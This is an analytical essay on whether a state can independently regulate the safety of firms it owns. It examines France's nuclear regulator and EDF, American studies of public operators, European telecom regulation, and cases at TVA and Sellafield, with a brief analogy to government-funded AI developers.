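# Independent safety regulation of state-owned technology champions: France's nuclear regulator as a precedent for national AI projects

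## The French state, its nuclear firms and their safety regulator

The French state owns Électricité de France (EDF), the company that operates every nuclear power reactor in France. A public authority acting in the name of the same state oversees the safety of those reactors and can order EDF to shut one down. If it does, EDF loses sales, and the state, as EDF's only shareholder, bears the loss. France has half a century of experience relevant to whether a regulator in this position can constrain both the firm and the government that owns it.

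A reactor that stands idle for a year costs EDF about €390 million in sales, at an illustrative price of €60 per megawatt-hour. This estimate takes the French nuclear output reported in EDF's *2025 annual results* (2026), 373 terawatt-hours (TWh; one TWh is a million megawatt-hours), and divides it evenly among 57 reactors, which gives about 6.5 TWh each. EDF paid the state €2 billion during 2025, and its board then proposed a dividend of €1 billion for that year. The group also carries €51.5 billion of net debt. Faults are rarely confined to one reactor, because EDF built its fleet to a few standard designs. *Le modèle économique d'Électricité de France (EDF)* (2025), a report by France's state audit office, the Cour des comptes, describes this exposure as the downside of standardisation. In 2022, when EDF found corrosion in its reactors, it lost nearly 80 TWh of nuclear output and its return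 on capital turned negative.

A state has an ownership conflict when it sets safety rules for a firm whose losses it bears as owner. The state also has a financial reason to prevent a serious accident, since it would pay for much of the damage. But the cost of stopping a reactor is certain and falls in this year's accounts, while an accident is unlikely and may happen under a later government. The conflict is strongest with a state-owned champion, meaning a firm that a state owns wholly or in large part and supports as a strategic national asset.

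### The two firms and the two safety bodies

EDF dates from the law of 8 April 1946 that nationalised electricity and gas. It remained a public body until 2004, when the state turned it into a joint-stock company, and from November 2005 outside investors could buy a minority of the shares. The state kept a large majority. Its holding, including shares held through the public investment bank Bpifrance, was 83.68% at the end of 2020, 83.88% a year later and 89.01% at the end of 2022, according to EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2022*. The government announced in July 2022 that it would buy out the other shareholders, and completed the buyout on 8 June 2023, according to EDF's *Implementation of the squeeze-out procedure* (2023). The state has held 100% since then, and Parliament set this share in law on 11 April 2024. EDF presented the buyout as confirming the "fully sovereign nature"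 of nuclear generation. The firm supplied about three quarters of France's electricity in 2023, so a large shutdown affects national supply as well as the firm's profit.

The state formed Areva in 2001, chiefly from the reactor builder Framatome and the fuel company Cogema, and kept a large majority of the shares. Areva lost €4.8 billion in 2014 alone, and between 2015 and 2018 the government rescued it and broke it up. EDF bought the reactor business, which took back the name Framatome. According to the Cour des comptes, EDF now holds 80.5% of it and Japan's Mitsubishi Heavy Industries holds the rest. The fuel business became Orano. According to Orano's *Annual Activity Report 2025*, its sales to EDF include uranium, conversion, enrichment, and the treatment of used fuel under an agreement that runs to 2040. EDF expects to put around €30 billion into renewing Orano's plants, so a safety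 decision that hurts one firm can also hurt the other, and through it the state.

The Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN) was France's nuclear safety regulator from 2006. Five commissioners headed it, and by 2022 it had 516 people, including the commissioners. *France's new safety authority begins work* (World Nuclear News, 2007) lists 58 power reactors, 16 fuel-cycle plants and 61 research facilities under its initial oversight. ASN regulated only civil facilities and activities. The government appoints a separate official, proposed by the armed forces minister, to oversee naval reactors and weapons sites. On 1 January 2025 ASN became the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection (ASNR).

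The name changed because ASN merged with the Institut de radioprotection et de sûreté nucléaire (IRSN), a separate public institute with 1,770 employees in early 2023. Until the end of 2024, IRSN had provided most of ASN's outside technical advice. In *Rapport d'information sur l'évaluation du système dual en matière de sûreté nucléaire*, Dufour and Rome (2023), two members of the National Assembly, distinguished between inspectors, who check that a plant meets its safety standard, and experts, who ask whether the standard is good enough.

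Dufour and Rome also describe how the two bodies handled a difficult case. ASN sent IRSN written questions and a deadline. IRSN's engineers then sent questionnaires to the operator, visited the site and discussed draft recommendations with the operator before reporting to ASN. In the most complex cases, the report went first to a standing group of experts, some of them from the operators, and ASN wrote to the operator based on the group's advice. IRSN delivered 239 technical opinions to ASN in 2022. From 2016 ASN published these opinions, usually within a month, so anyone could compare the experts' recommendations with ASN's later requirements. Dufour and Rome were arguing against the merger, and their praise for the arrangement needs to be read with that in mind, but the procedure itself is not in dispute.

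### What else the state does

The state acts as a shareholder through the Agence des participations de l'État, a department of the economy ministry. Its head, Alexis Zajdenweber, told a committee of inquiry of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of Parliament, that the state set up the agency partly to distinguish its work as a shareholder from its other functions. The agency's portfolio contains 88 companies, and the Sénat, the upper house, lists EDF, Orano and what remains of Areva among them. The President of the Republic, not the agency, chooses who runs EDF, and appointed the current chairman and chief executive, Bernard Fontana, by decree on 7 May 2025 (EDF, 2025). For Orano, the President proposes a chairman and a parliamentary committee votes on the name, as the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 46* (2026) records for the reappointment of Claude Imauven.

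The state is also EDF's lender. EDF plans six reactors of a new type, the EPR2, at three existing sites. The Nuclear Policy Council, which the President chairs, settled the outline of the financing in March 2025. World Nuclear News' *Low electricity prices could impact EPR2 programme funding, auditor warns* (2026) gives the terms. A subsidised state loan is to cover 60% of the programme, with the money coming from the savings fund of the Caisse des Dépôts, a public financial institution. The state will also guarantee EDF a price of up to €100 per megawatt-hour, in 2024 euros, by paying the difference whenever the market price is lower. EDF estimated the cost at €72.8 billion in 2020 prices, which the Cour des comptes later converted to €84 billion in 2025 prices. In April 2026 the European Commission opened an in-depth inquiry into whether the support complies with EU state aid rules.

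The state also supports EDF less visibly, by forgoing dividends. For most of the decade after 2015 it took almost no cash dividends from the company, and it put in new capital several times. If electricity prices stay low, it may have to forgo dividends again while EDF builds the new reactors. The auditors think this could cost public finances as much as €65 billion between 2026 and 2040. The state went further with Areva, which it rescued.

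The government therefore has a stake in safety decisions well beyond the annual dividend. If the regulator makes EDF redesign part of an EPR2 or delays the reactor's start, it adds to the cost of a project that the state is mostly financing. A long shutdown of existing reactors removes revenue that EDF needs for the same project.

The government also controls energy planning. The energy minister draws up a multi-year programme for the country's electricity supply, and EDF must submit a strategic plan that fits it. The decision to order new reactors came from President Macron, who announced six EPR2s, with an option on eight more, in February 2022. The energy market regulator, the Commission de régulation de l'énergie, sets the tariffs that many households pay, and the Cour des comptes says EDF has to reconcile its profitability with the state's wish to contain energy bills. Keeping electricity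 cheap and EDF solvent while building new reactors is hard even without a safety problem.

Parliament legislates for both the nuclear firms and their regulator. In 2024 it wrote the state's ownership of EDF into law and, less than six weeks later, passed the act that created ASNR. In ASNR's translation, the act's official title includes the words "to meet the challenge of revitalizing the nuclear industry", an odd purpose for a law on safety governance. The title shows how closely lawmakers tied the regulator's design to the industry's expansion, though it does not prove that they meant to make the regulator more lenient.

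Finally, the state appoints the people who regulate it. According to Dufour and Rome, the President of the Republic named three of ASN's five commissioners, including the chair, and the presidents of the two houses of Parliament named one each. The law protected the commissioners once in office. Still, the President also announced the new reactors, chaired the council that settled their financing and appointed the head of EDF. Dividing the state's roles among separate offices does less than it might when the President has so much influence over them.

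### How safety oversight left the ministries

Safety oversight was once far less independent. In 1945 the government created the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), a public research body, to develop the uses of atomic energy. For almost three decades the CEA also checked the safety of nuclear installations, and from 1960 a commission inside it approved decisions to build, start up or modify them. This was self-regulation by government, because the same public body ran nuclear activities and enforced their safety rules.

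In 1973 the state moved oversight to a new service that was separate from the CEA but part of the industry ministry. The experts remained at the CEA, where the government gave them their own institute in 1976, an arrangement Dufour and Rome call a compromise. EDF, the ministry and the CEA's specialists discussed safety problems in standing groups, and the two parliamentarians say these groups made exchanges between operator, inspector and expert routine.

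The Chernobyl accident of 1986 damaged public trust in this system, partly because of controversy over what the public had heard about the radioactive cloud. In its own history, ASN credits the accident with establishing the case for a regulator more independent of industry. But oversight changed slowly. The industry ministry had sole charge of it until 1991, then shared it with the environment ministry, and by 2002 the health minister also had a role. Health scandals of the 1990s, over contaminated blood and mad cow disease, strengthened a different argument, that experts judge more freely when they are not also responsible for the decision. The creation of IRSN in 2002 took the nuclear experts out of the CEA.

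The law of 13 June 2006 took the regulator out of the ministries and made ASN an independent administrative authority, a public body that acts for the state without taking instructions from the government. André-Claude Lacoste, who had run the old ministerial directorate, became ASN's first chairman. This continuity of leadership makes it hard to credit everything ASN did afterwards to the new statute. The regulator and its main expert body remained separate until they merged in 2025.

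### Vessels, steam generators and ten-year reviews

All of EDF's power reactors in France are pressurised water reactors. Water flows past the nuclear fuel and carries away its heat. A pressure about 155 times that of the atmosphere keeps the water from boiling.

The reactor vessel is the steel container that holds the fuel and this water. Its walls are about 20 to 25 centimetres thick. An operator can replace the vessel's lid but not, in practice, the vessel itself. The plant has no back-up system that could cope with a burst vessel, so the safety case depends on showing that the steel will not break.

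A steam generator is a heat exchanger, more than 20 metres tall in the larger plants. Hot water from the vessel runs through thousands of thin tubes and boils a separate supply of water around them, producing steam that drives the turbine. French reactors have three or four steam generators each. Operators can replace them, but this is expensive and requires a long shutdown. Manufacturers forge both the bowl at the base of a steam generator and the domed ends of a vessel from very large pieces of steel, so the same steelmaking flaw can appear in both.

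Each French reactor undergoes a periodic safety review every ten years. French operating licences have no fixed end date, so the review takes the place of a renewal. EDF checks the reactor's condition, compares its design with current safety standards and proposes improvements. The regulator then sets the conditions for further operation. As the fleet has aged, the financial stakes of these reviews have grown, because EDF's ability to pay for its investments depends on running the existing reactors for longer, according to the Cour des comptes.

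A government that owns or funds an AI developer can face the same conflict, because it would gain from a powerful system and may also have to decide whether that system is safe enough to use. If its safety body delays the system, the government bears part of the loss as owner, funder or customer.

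## Whether governments regulate their own operators more weakly

In *Can the government regulate itself?* (1977), James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal asked whether one part of a government can make another part obey its rules. They suggested that even an efficient and responsive agency may fail when its job is to change how another agency behaves, and that this problem might matter more than the usual complaints about red tape and inefficiency. They warned that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible", and thought that anyone who wanted more regulation might have to leave day-to-day management in private hands.

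If governments regulate their own operators more weakly, France chose a bad arrangement for EDF. For decades, almost all the evidence came from case studies. Then the American political scientists Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, turned the argument into a theory they could test on thousands of facilities. They had in mind public agencies such as a city's water department, so the theory only partly fits a company like EDF.

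### Why a public operator might comply less

The theory assumes that an operator obeys a rule if obeying costs less than it expects to lose by breaking it. The regulator punishes a violation if it would lose more by tolerating the violation than by punishing it. Konisky and Teodoro argue that public ownership makes the operator less likely to obey and the regulator less likely to punish.

Complying with safety rules is harder for a public body than for a private firm, even though both pay the same for a filter or a pump. A private firm can usually pass the cost on to customers, at least if its competitors face the same rule, and a private monopoly can use a legal procedure to ask its price regulator for an increase. The head of a public utility has to persuade politicians to approve higher charges or new investment, and voters may object. EDF is between the two. It has customers, accounts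 and a dividend to pay, but its owner, the French state, also wants to keep energy bills down.

A public body, however, has less to lose from breaking the rule. A private firm caught in a violation can lose customers and share value, sometimes more than the fine, whereas a public monopoly's customers have no competitor to turn to. A public monopoly also has a better chance than a private firm of winning help from politicians. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the US federal government, lost a series of disputes with other agencies and in the courts over environmental law at its Tellico Dam, and then obtained an exemption from Congress. *Regulating Government* (Davies and Probst, 2001) describes a similar move in 1999. After a regulator penalised an army base in Alaska, Ted Stevens, one of the state's senators, inserted a clause in the defence budget that barred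 the military from paying environmental penalties without specific approval from Congress.

The regulator knows before it acts that politicians may later cancel a penalty, which would waste its effort and damage its standing. It may also depend on the service that the offender provides, and it cannot credibly threaten closure. Konisky and Teodoro point out that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could hardly put the US Navy out of business. When Davies and Probst interviewed federal officials, several used "we" or "us" to talk about another agency. The researchers suspect that such fellow feeling also affects enforcement, though they doubt that anyone could measure how much.

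A further legal obstacle in the United States is that the Justice Department, which acts as lawyer for almost all federal agencies, has refused since the Reagan administration to let one sue another. Its theory is that the President alone settles disputes inside the executive branch. The EPA can still issue administrative orders and penalties to other agencies, and under the same theory, those agencies cannot contest them in court. This strengthens the EPA on paper, but some officials told Davies and Probst that in practice the agency is "toothless" without the courts' backing.

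### A fine and a stop order

The ownership conflict affects some sanctions much more than others. Suppose a regulator fines a firm €10 million, and the state owns a share *s* of that firm. The state's holding loses €10*s* million in value, but the treasury receives the full €10 million, so the state's net gain is €10(1 − *s*) million. If the firm is private, *s* is 0, so the state gains €10 million and the shareholders lose it. At the end of 2021, when the French state held 83.88% of EDF, it would have lost about €8.4 million and collected €10 million, with outside shareholders bearing the difference. Since the 2023 buyout, *s* has been 1, so the state has no net gain from a fine.

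A stop order is a binding decision that keeps a facility from operating until a safety condition is met. The output is lost whoever owns the plant, though ownership changes who bears the loss. At the illustrative price used earlier, an idle French reactor costs EDF about €1.1 million a day in sales. The state loses *s* times that amount as owner, though it also saves a little on fuel and loses some tax. Unlike a fine, a stop order brings the treasury no payment. If the state owns the firm outright, it gets back the whole of any fine, so a single idle day costs it more than a fine of any size.

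A regulator that wants a violation to have consequences for the state has to halt operations. The state has more reason to resist a shutdown than any other decision, and that reason grows with its shareholding. Shutdowns are therefore much better evidence of whether a regulator can act against the government's interests than fines on EDF, which are weak evidence.

This arithmetic leaves out the reasons people inside the firm have to avoid a fine that costs the state nothing overall. The fine comes out of the firm's own budget, with no promise that the treasury will return the money. Managers may lose a bonus or a promotion over it, and a public finding of fault can embarrass a minister or worry EDF's lenders. The officials who manage the state's shareholdings answer for the value of those holdings, while other officials handle the receipts. Evidence is needed to establish how strong these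 reasons are.

### The case for a state owner

The example also leaves out accidents, where public ownership may help. Suppose a repair keeps a reactor idle for a month, costing €32 million in lost sales, but removes a one-in-10,000 chance of an accident that would do €400 billion of damage (the probability and the damage figure are invented). The expected saving is €40 million, so the country should want the repair. A private owner whose liability the law capped at €1 billion would save only €100,000 in expected damages, plus a share of the plant's value to it, and might well keep the reactor running. A state that owns the plant and would also pay for most of the damage has reason to count the whole €40 million.

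A state owner can also accept a lower profit, as France has done with EDF, and so leave the firm more money for safety work. *Regulation and state ownership*, a study of European telecommunications between 2000 and 2004, examines whether a government could abuse its double role as owner and regulator to disadvantage private competitors, and also whether combining the roles might help. Earlier research on firms with mixed ownership had supported both possibilities.

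This case assumes that a government gives proper weight to unlikely and distant accidents, and that it will spend the money it has on safety. Davies and Probst studied the US Energy Department's cleanup of its former nuclear weapons plants and concluded that management and willpower were lacking more than money was. Older economic work that Konisky and Teodoro cite found that public agencies tend to charge too little for their services and to provide lower quality than private firms. If so, the state's lack of interest in profit can lead to lower prices and leave nothing to spend on safer plants.

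### What the American data show

Konisky and Teodoro tested the theory on two federal laws, the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act. Both apply the same rules to public and private operators that do much the same work. For air pollution, they used EPA records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals. Governments owned 11% of the power plants and 18% of the hospitals. For drinking water, they used records from 2010 to 2013 on all 4,277 utilities serving at least 10,000 people, 89% of which were publicly owned.

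They then estimated the effect of public ownership, controlling for other influences. For power plants and hospitals, these were size, earlier inspections and penalties, and whether the facility had broken the rules the year before. For water utilities, they included water source, size and age. They also controlled for income, poverty, unemployment and ethnic make-up in the surrounding county, and for differences between states and between years. To study punishment, they looked only at facilities that had broken the rules.

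| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals: out of compliance during the year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Power plants and hospitals: "high-priority" violator | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Power plants and hospitals: any punitive measure after a violation | 1% less likely | No |
| Power plants and hospitals: fine after a violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
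| Water utilities: health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Water utilities: monitoring violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Water utilities: formal enforcement after a violation | 3% less likely | No |

The relative percentages make the gaps look larger than they are. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals were out of compliance in a typical year, and public ownership raised the chance of noncompliance by roughly one percentage point. About 5% of facilities fell into the high-priority category, which covers failures to meet core obligations, often persistent ones. Public ownership again added about one point.

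The gap between public and private utilities was widest for monitoring violations, in which a utility fails to take enough water samples, analyse them properly or report problems promptly. This is the most convincing result because management controls sampling and reporting, whereas a dirty river can cause a utility to break a health limit whoever owns it.

The evidence on punishment is thinner, because only the gap in fines is statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro argue that the smaller gaps still count, because their data cover almost every facility and every recorded violation. That is reasonable as a description of what happened in those years, but it is a weaker basis for saying that ownership caused the difference, since a gap of this size could have arisen by chance. Still, the pattern fits the worked example fairly well. Regulators punished public power plants and hospitals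 in some way about as often as private ones, but held back on fines, the one measure that moves money from one public account to another.

Of the 346 public power plants in the sample, 302 belonged to local governments and only 15 to the federal government. The EPA and state agencies enforce the Clean Air Act together, so in most cases the government enforcing the rules did not own the plant and lost nothing when the plant paid. The study is therefore a good test of whether public bodies comply less than private ones, but a poor test of the conflict that arises when a national champion's owner and regulator belong to the same state, as in France.

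The results also weaken outside the chosen industries. When Konisky and Teodoro extended the air pollution analysis to all large facilities that report to the federal government, public ones still appeared to comply less, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to the variety of facilities in the larger sample, which is plausible. For water utilities, the compliance gap held at every level of government. An earlier comparison of public and private water utilities concluded that they differed little, but Konisky and Teodoro read its results as broadly consistent with theirs.

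The article mentions privatisation only as one possible reform, alongside subsidies for compliance and tougher enforcement, though some readers will take its findings as an argument for privatisation, as Wilson and Rachal might have done. In an interview for Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, Konisky warned against simple conclusions. He said privatisation "could be a solution", but that it can also bring a loss of accountability and overspending on infrastructure. In a short policy brief in *Environmental Regulation*, Teodoro and Konisky (2015) also suggest stronger political leadership inside the regulated agencies and different incentives for regulators, reasoning that a political problem probably needs a political remedy. Selling a nuclear fleet that supplies most of a country's electricity would remove only part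 of the government's conflict of interest. The government would no longer lose the dividend when reactors stopped, but it would still have to worry about blackouts and bills.

### Evidence that public operators respond to enforcement

In the University of Kansas' *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, the economists Dietrich Earnhart and Sarah Jacobson asked instead what an operator does after the regulator has punished it. They followed large facilities in six states under a third American law, the Clean Water Act, month by month from September 1997 to January 2016. Their sample contained 728 private facilities and 1,787 public ones. Municipal sewage works made up 1,346 of the public facilities, and the rest included hospitals and power plants.

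Earnhart and Jacobson found that public facilities committed measurably fewer violations after an enforcement action against them, but found no significant effect among private facilities. The theory predicts nearly the opposite, because it expects private firms to be the ones that react to penalties. The private result does not prove that those firms ignored enforcement, and the private sample was less than half the size of the public one. But the public result is hard to reconcile with the idea that punishing public facilities is pointless. Earnhart and Jacobson suggest that motives other than money may drive public managers, and a calculation based only on the fine omits those motives.

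Earnhart and Jacobson also found that municipal sewage works exceeded their permitted discharges more often than private facilities did, as Konisky and Teodoro would expect. But regulators also took action against the sewage works more often, and the works were more diligent about reporting. The remaining public facilities had fewer discharge violations than private ones and received less attention from regulators. Sewage works have to treat whatever a city sends them, and Earnhart and Jacobson think forces beyond the managers' control explain some of the violations. Comparisons that group all public bodies together can easily blame a lax attitude for violations that come from the difficulty of the work.

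Crude totals can mislead in the same way. Davies and Probst reported that publicly owned facilities made up two-thirds of all major facilities in serious breach of the Clean Water Act. Taken alone, that share shows very little about how public owners behave, because it also depends on how many major facilities they own. Governments owned 71% of the major facilities in Earnhart and Jacobson's sample. The two figures cover different years and places, so the comparison is only approximate.

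American public bodies seem to break environmental rules somewhat more often than private firms in certain industries, and regulators seem to fine them less readily in some. There is no good evidence that enforcement against them fails.

### State-owned telephone companies

A study of European telephone companies comes closer to EDF's situation, because national governments owned these commercial firms and had also set up their regulators. *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes* (Edwards and Waverman, 2006) examined the fee that a new phone company paid the former monopoly to connect calls to the monopoly's customers. A high fee protects the former monopoly's profits and can ruin a new company. National regulators had the final say over the fee. In many countries the government still owned much of the former monopoly, so it had a direct financial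 interest in the regulator's decision.

Edwards and Waverman collected these fees for 15 EU countries from 1997 to 2003, a total of 101 observations. They scored each regulator's independence from government on 12 features, such as whether its members served fixed terms and whether it shared its powers with a ministry. Each feature counted for at most one point, and the average total was about 6.5.

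At that average score, a company that the state wholly owned received 0.46 eurocents a minute more than a fully private one would have. This was a large advantage, since the average fee over the period was 1.07 eurocents. Each additional point of independence reduced the advantage by 0.20 eurocents, so a regulator a little more than two points above the average would have eliminated it. Where the company was fully private, independence made almost no difference to the fee. The ownership conflict would produce this pattern, because a government with no shares in the company has no reason to press the regulator to favour it, and shielding the regulator from the government would therefore not change the fee.

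The study has weaknesses. Countries do not choose the design of their regulators at random, so something else about a country might explain both a strong regulator and low fees. Edwards and Waverman tried to address this with a second statistical method, which gave a similar advantage for state ownership (0.38 eurocents) and a larger effect for each point of independence (0.34). However, the method requires a new variable, and they built it by sorting their own independence scores into three groups, so it is not a truly separate source of information. An earlier study by Johannes Bauer also found higher fees under state ownership, but no effect from independence. Edwards and Waverman give that result little weight because the study used only one year of data from the 15 countries.

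France did not follow the average pattern. In 2003 the state still owned 59% of France Télécom, and the regulator's independence score was 6.5, almost exactly average. The French fee was 0.53 eurocents, against a European average of 0.71. One country cannot overturn the general result, and costs differ between countries, but the case shows that a French regulator could set a fairly low price for a majority state-owned company.

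Telephone fees are also much easier to study than nuclear safety. A regulator can adjust a fee by a fraction of a cent, and an outsider can compare the result across 15 countries. Decisions about cracked steel are rarer and more technical, and nobody can observe what a neutral regulator would have decided. A biased fee hurts rival companies, which have lawyers and good reason to complain. If a regulator is too lenient about a reactor, the people at risk may never find out. On the other hand, a serious nuclear accident would ruin both the owner and the regulator, and telephone pricing carries no comparable risk.

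### Three nuclear comparisons

The United States and Britain have both regulated government-owned nuclear operators. There are too few of these operators to analyze statistically, but their differences make them useful to compare.

The federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) runs several nuclear reactors as well as dams and coal plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent federal body, regulates TVA's reactors under the same rules as those of the private companies that run most American reactors. The President nominates both TVA's directors and the NRC's commissioners, so the regulator and the operator are not entirely separate.

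In 1985 TVA shut all five of its licensed reactors, at Browns Ferry in Alabama and Sequoyah in Tennessee, because of doubts about their safety. The NRC then insisted on approving each restart. The first reactor restarted in 1988, and one unit at Browns Ferry stayed idle until 2007, partly because TVA chose for many years not to spend the money needed to bring it back. A federal regulator can evidently keep a federal company's reactors off for years. But the case does not show that the NRC would have ordered the shutdown itself, because TVA acted first. The NRC did order a private company to shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987, after learning that operators had been asleep in the control room.

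TVA also shows a gap in the worked example. It is funded by electricity sales, not taxes, so when the NRC fines it, customers in the Tennessee Valley probably bear the cost, while the money goes to the federal treasury. The fine therefore does more than move money from one part of the government to another, even though the government owns 100% of TVA. The same could be true of EDF, to the extent that it can raise its prices.

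Public ownership does not seem to have made TVA an unusually dirty producer either, despite its long resistance to environmental law. Davies and Probst calculated that TVA generated 4.3% of the country's electricity and that its large power plants emitted the same share of the country's sulphur dioxide.

The US Energy Department owns the plants that make and maintain nuclear weapons, hires contractors to run them, and mostly sets and enforces its own nuclear safety rules there. In 1988 Congress created an outside body, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, to oversee these sites. The board can investigate and publish recommendations, which the Secretary of Energy must answer but may reject. It cannot fine anyone or order work to stop, so it relies on expertise and publicity.

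The department's record is poor. Davies and Probst rank its nuclear sites as the worst hazardous waste problem in the United States, and cite a 1995 federal estimate that cleanup would cost $200 billion to $350 billion over 75 years. Other authorities had few ways to make the department clean up faster. The EPA could not take it to court. When Ohio sued the department, the Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that states could not fine federal bodies for past breaches of two major environmental laws.

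Public ownership may not account for all of this. Much of the contamination dates from the early Cold War, when the government put weapons production ahead of almost everything else and kept the work secret. Private contractors ran the sites throughout. The record therefore cannot separate the effect of ownership from the effects of secrecy and military urgency. It does show how little an outsider can do about a government operator without the power to stop it. The federal government owns both the weapons sites and TVA, but only TVA's reactors need an outside regulator's permission to run.

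Sellafield, a nuclear site in north-west England, allows a rough comparison of how Britain regulates the same operator under private and then public control. The site stores most of the country's most dangerous nuclear waste and belongs to a public body, the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority. A private consortium controlled Sellafield Ltd, the company that runs the site, from 2008 until the authority took the company back into public ownership in 2016. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear safety and security regulator, has helped to prosecute the company under both arrangements. In 2013, under the consortium, a court fined it £700,000 for sending radioactive waste to an ordinary landfill site. Under public ownership, courts fined it £380,000 in 2019 after a worker suffered plutonium contamination, and £332,500 in 2024 after it pleaded guilty to cyber security failures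 over four years.

State ownership did not stop the regulator from taking the company to court. The smaller fines after 2016 do not prove leniency, because the offences were quite different and judges, not the ONR, set the amounts. However, English courts may substantially reduce a fine for a safety offence if the fine would damage a public body's services. This rule is sensible for a hospital, but it weakens the penalty for public operators in general.

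The fines were tiny. Sellafield Ltd spends more than £2 billion a year, most of it public money, so the 2024 fine came to less than an hour and a half of its spending. Financially, this is the worked example with *s* equal to 1, because the taxpayer funds the company, the company pays the fine, and the treasury receives it. Any effect the prosecution had must have come from the public conviction and its consequences for the careers of the people responsible.

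The British case does not show how well the ONR would regulate if it had to impose a large loss on the state. Sellafield sells almost nothing, so an idle plant there does not reduce the government's revenue as an idle French reactor would. Stopping work can even make the site more dangerous, because much of that work is removing waste from old, leaking buildings.

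## What makes a regulator independent, and where ASN falls short

Edwards and Waverman scored telephone regulators by adding up twelve features, so a strength in one could make up for a weakness in another. That may not be true of safety regulators. The American board that oversees nuclear weapons plants, for example, lacks the power to stop work, and no amount of publicity makes up for that. It therefore helps to examine each protection separately and identify who could get around it.

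Formal independence is the legal protection a regulator has, such as fixed terms and freedom from instructions, and can be established by reading the statute. Independence in practice is a regulator's demonstrated ability to decide against the interests of the government and the firm, so it can be judged only from decisions that went against those interests. A commissioner with a secure post may still give way to a minister, and an official with no legal protection may be stubborn enough to hold out.

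International law requires fairly little of states on regulatory independence. Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, quoted in ASNR's *Les acteurs du contrôle de la sûreté nucléaire et de la radioprotection* (2026), obliges each state to give its regulator adequate powers, skills and resources, and to separate it effectively from any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. European directives of 2009 and 2014 repeat and strengthen these duties. ASN's chairman, Pierre-Franck Chevet, told Parliament in 2015 that ASN had wanted the 2014 directive to contain more obligations on independence than it did.

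### Appointment, removal and instructions

A college of five commissioners takes ASNR's main decisions. As at ASN, the President of the Republic chooses three of them, including the chair. Under ASNR's internal rules, set out in *Décision n° 2025-DC-005* (2025), three members form a quorum, a majority of those present decides, and the chair breaks a tie. The President's three appointees can therefore outvote the other two on any question, and could take a decision alone if the others were away.

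Parliament has some say over the chair. When the President proposed Pierre-Marie Abadie in October 2024, a committee of the Assemblée nationale (2024) questioned him in public and then voted by secret ballot, and a Senate committee held its own hearing. The two committees can block a candidate only if at least three-fifths of their combined votes oppose the candidate. *Amendement n° CD304*, proposed by Saint-Huile, Bassire and colleagues during the debate on the 2024 law, would have cut the President's appointments to the college to two and given the third to the head of the Economic, Social and Environmental Council, an advisory assembly. The amendment, which failed, would have removed the President's built-in majority but left the President the choice of chair.

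Commissioners are hard to remove. They work full-time for a single six-year term. According to ASN, the college of commissioners must establish by majority vote that a member can no longer serve or has resigned. The President can also dismiss a commissioner for a serious breach of duty. A President who used this power to punish a commissioner for an unwelcome shutdown would have to act openly, and the commissioner could challenge the dismissal before the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court.

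Commissioners cannot serve a second term, so none of them has to please the President to be reappointed. But the ban also means that most will want another post after six years, and the French state has many to offer.

Commissioners may not take instructions from the government or anyone else. Chevet told Parliament that ASN was independent of everyone with a view on energy policy, including ministers, operators and environmental groups. The rule prevents a minister from ordering the college to let a reactor run, but a minister can still call the chair to warn of electricity shortages in January.

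### Budget and staff

Chevet gave that account in April 2015 to OPECST, Parliament's office for assessing science and technology. In OPECST's *Présentation, ouverte à la presse, du rapport annuel* (2015), he also said that about 1,000 people at ASN and IRSN worked on nuclear oversight, and that the two bodies needed 200 more but had received 30. He thanked the government for trying, in a tight budget, but concluded that the funding system had to change. He wanted a dedicated tax, under Parliament's control, that would rise and fall with the workload. Much of that workload was arriving at the time, including EDF's 40,000-page application to start up its new reactor at Flamanville, in Normandy.

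Marc Mortureux, who had just left his post as head of risk prevention at the ecology ministry, told a committee of inquiry under oath that he thought ASN and IRSN had enjoyed privileged treatment for a decade (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de M. Marc Mortureux*, 2018). His colleague Philippe Merle compared ASN's 500 people, for about 130 major nuclear installations, with the 1,300 inspectors who covered 40,000 other industrial sites. The comparison slightly overstates ASN's advantage, because its 500 people were not all inspectors and they also oversaw hospitals and the transport of radioactive material. Even so, it is hard to argue that the government was keeping its nuclear regulator short of resources.

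ASNR's college now gives an opinion each year on the resources the regulator needs, but the government still proposes the budget and Parliament votes on it. A finance minister could therefore weaken the regulator through budget cuts alone. Even the fees that ASNR charges for its services go to the budget of the ministry responsible for risk prevention, under an April 2025 decree listed in ASNR's *Les actualités réglementaires* (2026).

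Funding ASNR through a tax on operators would take it out of the annual budget round. But EDF would presumably pay most of the tax, and could then complain that its regulator cost too much. Setting the rate in law for several years would reduce this problem.

### Expertise and shared careers

IRSN's experts had their own management, but ASNR has employed most of them since the merger. The 2024 law (Ineris, *Loi n° 2024-450 du 21/05/24*, 2024) requires ASNR to keep some separation between experts and decision-makers. In each case, one person must be responsible for the expert assessment and another for the decision, or for the draft that goes to the college.

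ASNR's internal rules set out how officials get expert advice. The official handling a case discusses the questions with the lead expert, then sends a written request, and the experts reply with an opinion. If senior experts see an important problem that nobody has asked about, they can request an assessment, or begin one themselves after talking to the other managers concerned. These rules are sensible, but the experts and the officials who use their work now answer to the same director-general and chair, who can decide which questions deserve staff time. Before the merger, the head of IRSN could defend an unwelcome finding from outside the regulator.

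The operator can also put pressure on the regulator, because it holds most of the information. Mortureux told the deputies that an operator's knowledge of its own plant was irreplaceable. If EDF sends a file late or incomplete, ASNR has to wait, ask again or decide with less evidence than it wanted. The regulator can respond by withholding permission, which is one reason this power matters so much.

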